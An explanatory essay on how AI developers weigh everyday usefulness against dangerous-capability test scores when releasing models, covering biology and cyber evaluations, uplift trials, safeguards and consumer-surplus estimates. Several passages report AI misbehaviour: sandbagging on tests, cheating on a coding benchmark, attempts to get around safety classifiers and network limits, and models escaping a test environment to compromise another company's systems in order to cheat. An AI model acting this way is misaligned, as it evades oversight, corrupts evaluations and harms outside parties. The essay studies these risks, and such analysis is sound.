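# Practical Benefits Versus Dangerous-Capability Scores in AI Release Decisions

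## The release decision and what it weighs

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about who may use a newly trained model and on what terms. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make this choice several times a year. Each new model usually writes better code than the last one and gives more useful answers about work, study or health. It usually also scores somewhat higher on tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The question is when releasing such a model does more good than harm.

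The two kinds of score tend to rise together because they depend on much of the same skill. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model is better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, at finding software flaws, even though the company did not train it specifically for cyber tasks. Anthropic attributes such skill to general improvement. People in the field call such abilities "dual use", since a programmer who wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may type the same request.

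The benefits of release are small for each person, but they reach millions of people and begin on the day of release. The harm is an event that may never happen, but it could kill thousands of people and would fall largely on those who had never used the product. Developers can observe how customers benefit, but before release they have only a test score as a proxy for the harm.

### Mundane utility

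People in this debate call the everyday benefits "mundane utility", meaning the ordinary practical value people get from an AI system, such as help with work, study, coding or health questions. The phrase goes back to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly survey of AI news, and it appears as a heading in the first of the series, *AI #1* (2023). Microsoft had just added a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, to its Bing search engine, and much of the post concerns the chatbot's threats against users and its declaration of love to a reporter. Under "Mundane Utility", Mowshowitz discussed whether chat is a good way to search. He liked that a chatbot keeps track of earlier questions and can take the user's purpose into account. He disliked that it made things up; one report he cited had found errors in 7 of 15 answers about recent news. For search, Sydney's odd outbursts bothered him much less, since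 a user can restart the chat. The post later discusses the possibility of AI destroying everything of value.

Mowshowitz did not define "mundane utility", so readers have to infer its meaning from what he files under it. By 2026 his weekly posts had standing sections called "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility". Mowshowitz's *AI #155* (2026) lists under the first heading flattering a company's customer-service bot to get a discount and making everyday software slightly less bad. Mowshowitz's *AI #161 Part 1* (2026) adds getting Anthropic's assistant Claude to explain why an insurance policy does cover a pipe and, with a question mark, keeping Indian trains from hitting elephants. Most of these uses are trivial on their own. A new drug does not fit the phrase well, though it is also a practical benefit to weigh against dangerous-capability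 scores.

Mowshowitz weighs mundane utility against existential risk, the risk that AI leads to human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023), a commentary on an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he writes that too little concern about AI would probably get people killed, while too much could leave them with far less mundane utility, a declining economy and continued exposure to other catastrophes. He wants to hold back the most capable systems until people know how to build them safely, without restricting the benefits of ordinary AI. He worries that regulators will instead restrict everyday uses while the most advanced development continues. In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), he attributes a similar worry to the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, and suggests that it explains why both dismiss warnings about AI so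 broadly.

Mowshowitz often describes such disputes as "talking price", meaning that everyone accepts some trade is worth making but they disagree over the terms. He would accept a risk of extinction above 2%, but far below 50%, to build human-level AI rather than never build it. Those figures concern the whole future of the technology, so they do not apply to a single product. The question of how much risk the benefits justify still applies, but it is harder to answer for a product than it sounds, because the dangers that developers test for include many that fall well short of extinction.

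### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general scheme for building such tests into decisions about training and release. Its 21 co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Earlier testing had been scattered. For example, ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had examined whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread and sustain themselves without human help.

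Shevlane and colleagues distinguish dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model is able to do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to do things like seek power or resist shutdown. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems. Their rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. They define extreme harm as, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable disruption of the political order. Because the rule assumes misuse or harmful ends, it classifies models by the harm they could cause without estimating how likely that harm is.

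In practice four domains now matter most, and Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026, illustrate all of them.

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic distinguishes two model capabilities. The first is significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon. The second is replacing the rare experts needed to develop new kinds. Anthropic's tests include virology questions that include images, and an exercise in designing DNA fragments that would get past the screening at companies that synthesise DNA to order.

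The second domain is cyberattacks, where testers separately measure whether a model can find a weakness in software and whether it can turn that weakness into a working attack. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding weaknesses, but far worse at exploiting them than Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model in this field at the time.

Automated AI research, the third, is a worry because a system that could do the work of a large, first-rate research team might advance AI or weapons faster than governments could adjust. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was not at that level, partly because it had seen no sustained doubling of its own rate of progress that it could attribute to AI.

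The last domain, sabotage by the model, does not require a malicious user. The concern is that an AI system that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive systems could secretly act against its operators' wishes. The risk depends on the model's inclination as well as its ability, so a test score alone is less informative here than in the other three domains.

For each domain, a developer can set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards (measures that reduce harm from a capable model) or other action. The thresholds are written in words, and it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic says it cannot be fully confident whether Opus 5 could significantly help a novice make a known weapon, and as a precaution it treats the model as though it could. It therefore applied safeguards, including classifiers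 (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), checks on anyone exempted from the blocking, rewards for people who find ways around it, and security against theft of the model. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released, though often under different conditions.

Developers report all this in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long, with weapons and cyber results near the front and results for coding, office work and healthcare near the back. It covers both sides of the release decision, but in units that can't be added together. The results are shares of virology questions and programming tasks, not numbers of lives or hours. The 2023 scheme described by Shevlane and colleagues doesn't provide a way to compare them, because its pre-release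 review covers whether a model is safe to deploy and what guardrails it needs, but not what users would gain.

### The forms of release

Developers have at least six release options and can combine them, although people often argue as though the only choices were to give everyone the model or withhold it.

General release makes a model available to the public, normally through an app or an interface that other companies build into their software. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model.

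A developer can also make a general release with stronger safeguards than it applied to earlier models. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced Fable 5, a model with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. According to Anthropic, this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told the news outlet Axios that some of the affected users are doing nothing wrong. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the launch settings as deliberately conservative, with some legitimate scientific and security work going to the older model. Mowshowitz, reviewing the system card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), found the biology classifiers much too broad, but thought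 many complaints wrongly compared Fable 5 with an unfiltered version of the same model. In his view Anthropic was never going to offer that version to the public, so the realistic alternative was the older model all of the time.

In a restricted release, a developer gives a model only to users it has vetted. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it at first to a small group of cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic also planned a separate programme for selected biology researchers, which would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber filters. A developer can therefore make different release decisions about a single model for each capability and each group of users.

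Developers can also delay a release. This gives testers more time and lets engineers improve the filters, but the public goes without the new model's benefits for some weeks or months. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about launch dates, so that they can still change the plan after a worrying result. The researchers expect safe deployment to be gradual in many cases, with wider access as evidence accumulates.

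A developer may keep a model for internal use only, which removes the risk from outside users but not every risk. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model used as a coding assistant inside an AI company could insert subtle weaknesses into the company's code, and they suggest testing for this before internal use begins. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it caught occasional attempts by the model to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. These attempts occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs, and the model appeared to be trying to finish its assigned task.

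Releasing open weights is at the opposite end of the range. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up a model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. This gives students, small companies and outside researchers a freedom that no hosted service offers. In the interview that Mowshowitz discusses, Bostrom observed that people will remove whatever safeguards an open model has. The developer also cannot withdraw an open model as it can a hosted one. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it.

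### An invented example

The following case is invented, and simpler than any real one. A developer runs an assistant with 50 million users and has trained a new version. The new version is somewhat better at common requests such as drafting letters, explaining homework, fixing spreadsheets, and making sense of a doctor's note. The developer has also given it a biology troubleshooting test, in which it must work out why laboratory procedures failed. A student in a teaching laboratory needs this skill, and so would someone trying to grow a pathogen. The previous version got 40% of the questions right, and the new one gets 46%. The previous version will stay available whether or not the developer releases the new one.

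One could accurately report that result as a rise of six percentage points, 15% more correct answers or 10% fewer wrong ones. Real gains can be larger. On the virology questions with images, Anthropic recorded scores of 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.59 for Claude Opus 5, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic counts a score as notable once it reaches the expert average. Both models were well above that threshold, so it could not distinguish the new model from the old one.

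The developer in the example could choose any of the six forms of release: give the new version to all 50 million users, send their questions about laboratory work to the old version, give the full model only to biologists it has vetted, wait, keep the model for its own staff, or publish the weights. Because the old version stays available, users who are refused the new one lose only the improvement. This includes users with bad intentions, who can still ask the old version laboratory questions, 40% of which it answers correctly.

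## What a higher test score says about expected harm

In the invented example, the rise from 40% to 46% on the biology test describes only the model. Expected harm also depends on who uses the model, what else those people need to cause harm, and what happens if they succeed, none of which the test measures.

To estimate expected harm from a test score, a developer must first judge what the model can do when a skilled person gets the most out of it. The developer must then estimate uplift, which is how much more likely or able a person is to complete a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. The estimate also depends on how many serious attempts people make each year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attempt would cause.

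For one kind of user, such as novices working alone, the arithmetic is simple. Let N be the number of serious attempts a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and H the harm from a success. Expected harm is then N × p × H a year. If everyone who makes an attempt uses the model, and it multiplies their chance of success by an uplift U, the added harm is

N × p × (U − 1) × H.

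The developer would add this up over every kind of user. The test score is evidence about U, and sometimes about N, since some people will try something only once it becomes easier, but it is not itself a term in the formula. Errors in the terms multiply, so someone who is wrong by a factor of three about each of N, p and H could be wrong by a factor of 27 about the product.

### From a score to real ability

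A model's score can vary widely with elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its full ability through prompting, tools, extra attempts or further training. Weak elicitation produces a low score, and a patient attacker could get more out of the model. Refusals also lower the score, because a model gets no credit for a question it declines, even if it could have answered. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that models can "sandbag", or do badly on a test on purpose, which hides abilities that may surface after release.

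What a model can do also depends on the budget for running it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, ran several through a simulated attack on a company network and plotted their progress against the number of tokens (chunks of text, often a word or part of one) they used. Some attempts ran to 100 million tokens. The institute also estimates the length of cyber task that models can finish with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it found that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The newer figure assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which an attacker with more money could exceed.

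Extra attempts can raise a score a lot, but they help only a user who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of unusual biology questions, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because an attacker couldn't check which answers were right. Checking is often much easier in hacking, because the attack either works or fails.

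Elicitation can also push a score too high. Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 4.5 could speed up computer code, using a set-up that kept prompting the model to look for further gains. The prompting often led the model to break the rules of the task, and the automatic grader did not detect the violations. The scores therefore reflected willingness to cheat as well as skill, and Anthropic stopped trusting two versions of the test.

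A higher score may also be noise. Suppose the biology test in the example has 200 questions. Sampling error alone gives the six-point gap a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +16 points, so the new version might be no better. With 2,000 questions, the interval would shrink to about 3 to 9 points. Real scores show similar variation. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on the virology questions with images, lower than the 0.50 of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. On the AI Security Institute's hardest set of hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today. A gap that small is a poor reason to release one model and withhold the other.

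Even a precise score may be uninformative if the test is saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to separate the worrying ones from the rest. When Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Anthropic already regarded the virology test as saturated because an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had passed the expert average. Opus 4.5 also saturated tests of AI research, scoring 0.604 on a set of tasks where Anthropic had said a score below 0.6 would rule out a dangerous level of ability.

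A model that cannot do the small parts of a job surely cannot do the whole job, but a model that can do the parts may still fail at the whole. So when such a test saturates, the developer loses evidence of safety without gaining much evidence of danger. In this case Anthropic relied on judgment instead, surveying 18 of its technical staff, most of them heavy users of its coding tool. None thought Opus 4.5 could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, though two came fairly close to saying so.

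### Measuring uplift with people

The direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model, give others only ordinary tools, and compare the results. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to do this routinely. They define harmful capability uplift (U) as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference. If people without AI score zero and people with it score above zero, the ratio is infinite, and the researchers would flag that result for the closest scrutiny.

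The researchers recommend at least three groups: people with web search and other common tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-only group shows whether users contribute anything or merely pass on what the model wrote. Most social scientists consider it worse to report an effect that isn't there than to miss a real one, but here the researchers consider it worse to miss one. They therefore recommend making a trial large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. A finding of "no significant difference" shouldn't count as reassurance unless the trial also shows that any effect lies within limits set in advance.

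No one can ethically run such a trial on a real attack, so participants work on harmless stand-ins. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on a stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone relies on it. They also suggest using past trials to fit a statistical model that predicts uplift from ordinary test scores, and running a new human trial whenever the prediction crosses a set level. Such a model would let developers estimate uplift from a score, which they can't do now. But fitting it would take far more trials than exist, and the trials they reviewed often had small samples or lacked proper control groups.

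Anthropic has run the best-known series of these trials. In its trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as uplifts of 1.70x and 2.53x. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8x would keep risk acceptable and that 5x or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but close enough that Anthropic said it could not rule out the danger and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

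Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and credits only Anthropic with a trial of this kind, but Vaccaro and colleagues list earlier ones by OpenAI and Meta, none with a significant result.

The figure of 2.53 is easy to misread. It is a ratio of marks for a written plan, and every plan in the trial contained at least one critical failure. If none of the plans would have worked, the model raised the quality of failed plans by a factor of 2.53, and the trial leaves open how much it raised the chance of success. The thresholds have a problem of their own. With a control group at 25%, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached 5. (Anthropic's alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two averages.)

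Measured uplift also depends on how the test is graded. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7, taken from its system card. After Deloitte updated its marking scheme, Anthropic reported 1.53 for the same model. That change is larger than the measured difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

A later trial on reconstructing a virus measured uplift of 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not run uplift trials for Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 because it judged that neither was more capable overall than a model it had already assessed. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but it means the evidence on uplift gets older while the models improve.

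Other researchers have found larger effects on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using the internet on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

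Hands-on laboratory work looks different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

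To meet the main criterion, a participant had to complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. The estimated probability that the effect was positive was 85.5%.

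The trial was too small for its main question. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the models were harmless. The trial does provide evidence against very large effects. For the three core tasks, the interval for the simple ratio of success rates ends at 2.62, well below the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect a trial should be able to detect.

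The gap between 4.16 and 1.42 arises partly because written tasks don't test hands-on laboratory work. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Novices may also not get all the help a model can provide. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the group with AI never uploaded an image, and that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

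If uplift is limited by how well people can use a model, it can rise after release without any change to the model, as people learn to use it or someone builds a better interface. Hong and colleagues say their estimate of 1.42 may not be suitable as a measure of the worst case. Models have also improved a lot since the summer of 2025, so it would be a mistake to apply that estimate to a model from late 2026.

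I think the written trials are best read as evidence about planning and the laboratory trial as evidence about doing.

 

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reaches a similar position from a policy perspective. It concludes that existing tests are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because they reveal so little either way. Epoch AI still considers Anthropic's precaution over Opus 4 largely justified.

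### When a few points matter

How much a small gain in score matters depends on how the skill fits into the whole task. Take the 40% and 46% from the example, and suppose that a harmful project requires someone to solve five such problems in a row, with no second chances. The old version would get them through about 1% of the time and the new version about 2%, so six points on the test double the chance of success. Now suppose that the project has only one such problem, and the user can try five times and recognise a right answer. The chance is then 92% with the old version and 95% with the new one, which is almost no change. (Both calculations assume that each try is independent of the others.)

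Expected harm may also stay the same despite a higher score, if a lack of the tested skill isn't what holds people back. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the path to a harmful outcome to a ladder leading up to a gate. Each actor already has some rungs, such as money, expertise or equipment, and AI can add others. A model that explains how to enrich uranium doesn't supply the centrifuges, so it may do little for a novice but a good deal for a well-equipped laboratory that lacks one piece of knowledge.

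Tests can fail to measure the skill that limits what a model can do. Claude Opus 5 matched or slightly beat the stronger Mythos 5 on several automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave both models a benign project to run by themselves, with 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. The first time, it dropped part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs, and the second time it produced none. Both times it got stuck endlessly checking its own work. Three runs is a very small sample, but short, well-defined questions would not reveal this kind of failure.

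In cybersecurity, by contrast, models went from never succeeding at a test to succeeding every time within one generation. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weak route for models to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Twelve runs is a small sample, and 12 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of around 80%, but luck can't plausibly explain the change from Sol.

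On other tests, success rates rose more steadily between the same two generations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, reports that success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top, "elite" category. The two sets of results are compatible because an attack on a whole network is a long series of steps, and a model that fails at one essential step cannot complete the attack. A model's ability can therefore grow for some time before its success rate rises at all.

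This had begun to appear in April on an easier network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The AI Security Institute reports that no model before Mythos Preview had finished the attack.

Cost fell as well. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Both models had perfect success rates, so comparing those rates would not show this difference. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

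The result could overstate or understate what the models can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network or responding, so the test cannot show whether the models would escape detection. A configuration mistake also gave them more access at the start than the institute had intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. On the other hand, the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, in which case the jump was partly one of efficiency.

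### Attempts, success and damage

A capability test doesn't measure how many people want to do harm. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that governments know things about attackers' plans and intentions that the company does not. For cyberattacks, developers at least have a record of real use. By late 2025, Anthropic had disrupted a partly AI-automated espionage campaign, which it attributed to a state, and criminals who used AI models in extortion attempts. Biological catastrophes are too rare to provide such a record, so developers have to guess how many people want to cause one.

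A more capable model may also increase the number of attempts. If an attack that once took a skilled team now costs $168 in computing, people who would never have assembled a team may try it. An attempt also doesn't require a person with bad intentions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had broken out of their testing environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, apparently to get information that would help them cheat. CSIS treats the incident as a combination of dangerous ability and misbehaviour. The formula with N attackers and an uplift U fits such events badly, because the model is both the tool and the attacker.

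The chance that an attempt succeeds also depends on things the model doesn't supply. In biology these include materials, equipment and manual skill learned only by practice. CSIS cites an AI Security Institute study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, but points out that this result concerns writing, not production. Cyberattacks face fewer physical barriers, so greater model ability leads more directly to more successful attacks. But defenders can use the same ability. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

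The potential damage also differs between domains. A pathogen can spread far beyond where it is released, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for putting biology first. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it had set no formal threshold for cyber ability because it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which no past attack had done. OpenAI has a top "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model can reach by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. That definition doesn't specify how much damage the attack would do. A ten-point rise in a cyber score can therefore imply a very different change in expected harm from a ten-point rise in a biology score, even if every other estimate is right.

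### Results with and without safeguards

The AI Security Institute tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled and cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. Hong et al. and Anthropic also used models without some or all of their usual protections. This is the right way to find out what a model can do. The results approximate what someone could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model, and they matter most if a developer publishes the weights.

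A score measured with safeguards off poorly describes what an ordinary user of a hosted service can do. Vaccaro and colleagues want participants in uplift trials to use the interface the public would have, which normally means leaving the safeguards on. But if a developer reports only results with safeguards on, a very capable model can look harmless, and readers will not learn how much depends on the safeguards working. Reporting only results with safeguards off makes every improvement look like an equal increase in public danger. Publishing both, for the new model and the old one, would show how much of a rise in ability reaches the public.

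Removing safeguards doesn't guarantee the highest score. On one long virology task, Anthropic found that the finished versions of its Claude 4 models did better than the versions it had trained without safeguards. For its biology tests of Opus 5, Anthropic tested several versions, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test.

### The example in numbers

Suppose the world can expect 0.01 biological catastrophes a year, or one a century, without the new version of the assistant. This figure is invented for easy arithmetic. It could represent ten serious attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. Suppose also that the new version has an uplift of 1.1 compared with the old one, which stays available. The chance of success per attempt rises to 0.11%, and the expected number of catastrophes rises to 0.011 a year. Before safeguards, the release adds 0.001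 catastrophes a year, or one per thousand years.

An uplift of 1.1 is a plausible guess for one step between models. In the virus trial, dividing the ratio for Opus 4.5 by the ratio for Opus 4 gives 1.08, although those are ratios of marks, not of successful attacks. But the developer cannot derive the uplift from its own test, because the same result is consistent with added risks that differ by a factor of about thirty. If an attacker can try five times and recognise a right answer, a rise in the test score from 40% to 46% multiplies the chance of success by about 1.03, and the release adds about 0.0003 catastrophes a year. If the attacker must solve five problems in a row, the same rise multiplies the chance by about 2, and the release adds 0.01 catastrophes a year.

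Expected harm also depends on the number of attempts. If the new version has an uplift of 1.1 and also leads two more people a year to try, twelve attempts at 0.11% each give 0.0132 expected catastrophes a year. The added risk is then 0.0032 a year, more than three times the original figure, even though the biology score is still 46%.

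## What the public gains from a release

A developer has to set the added risk against what its users would gain from the new version. In the invented example, 50 million people already have the old version, so the gain is the improvement and not the whole value of having an AI assistant. The improvement also counts only for the time that users would otherwise have waited for it. If a developer delays a model by three months, the public loses three months of the difference between two models. The benefit of releasing now is therefore:

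users × added value per user per month × months of delay avoided + benefits to non-users

People who never use the product can still benefit from it, for instance when a doctor uses it to catch an error or a programmer uses it to fix a flaw in a bank's software. The product can also harm them, so the last term may be negative.

The number of users is the easiest term to estimate. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 115 million Americans aged 18 to 64 use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), based on a survey in which 56% of adults reported using it. The length of a delay is largely the developer's choice. The added value per user is much harder to estimate.

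### Why developers measure danger more than usefulness

Developers test for danger before release because their policies call for it and because some mistakes are irreversible. They can learn about usefulness later, from what customers buy and how often they come back, but they need to know before release whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. There are also only a few main dangers to test for, while an assistant's uses range from homework to insurance disputes. Even if a developer did estimate the benefits, the estimate would look like advertising because it came from the company selling the product.

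Announcements of new models compare them with the old ones, but seldom in a unit that anyone could add up. A higher score on a coding test, for example, is harder to convert into money than a lower running cost. On its home page, Anthropic advertises that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work. A company that spent $1,000 a month on Opus 5 would save about $400 a month on the same work, which gives a minimum for its added benefit.

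A developer could measure the added value directly by offering a random sample of users money to go back to the old version for a month. It could also give the new version to a random group of users and compare how long people with and without it take to finish the same tasks. Unlike the uplift trials in biology, a trial of spreadsheet help could use real tasks and tens of thousands of people.

### What AI as a whole is worth to its users

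The best available figures are for the total value of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They fitted a curve to the answers to estimate how many users would keep AI at each price. The area under the curve, up to $500, gives an average value of $124.50 per user per month. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year.

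The median was only $11.40, so half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for about that much or less, while 12% refused even $500. If each of those who refused counts as $500, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average, so nearly half of the estimated benefit goes to about one user in eight. The estimate also rests on answers to a hypothetical question. The economists acknowledge that such answers can be biased, but they consider the $500 cap conservative.

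Sales figures would miss most of this value. An earlier article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated the American consumer surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in revenue for the main developers.

Changes in the survey average over time are limited evidence of how much value new models add. In July 2025 the same kind of survey gave an average of $98 a month, so the average rose by $26.50 in eight months. If better models caused the whole rise, each month of progress across all developers added about $3.30 to the monthly value per user. The true figure is probably lower, because people also learned to use the tools and started using them at work.

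The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that the average value per user stopped rising after March 2026 and had fallen slightly by July. The total still grew, to $183 billion, because of new users. Late adopters may care less about AI and pull the average down, so the fall doesn't prove that the spring's new models added nothing. But it makes it hard to assume that every release adds a lot for the typical user. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and suggest that the average user may find it easy to substitute one tool for another.

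### Controlled studies of work and health

Controlled studies measure more concrete outcomes, such as how long a task takes and how good the result is. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour with the assistant, and the least experienced agents improved the most.

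Other results were negative. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) found that management consultants worked faster and better with GPT-4 on most tasks. But on a task chosen to be beyond the model's ability, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. AI made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models in that trial are long out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason for caution about measures that rely on users' own estimates of how much AI helps them, including the surveys of consumer surplus. METR later had trouble repeating the trial because many programmers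 no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI.

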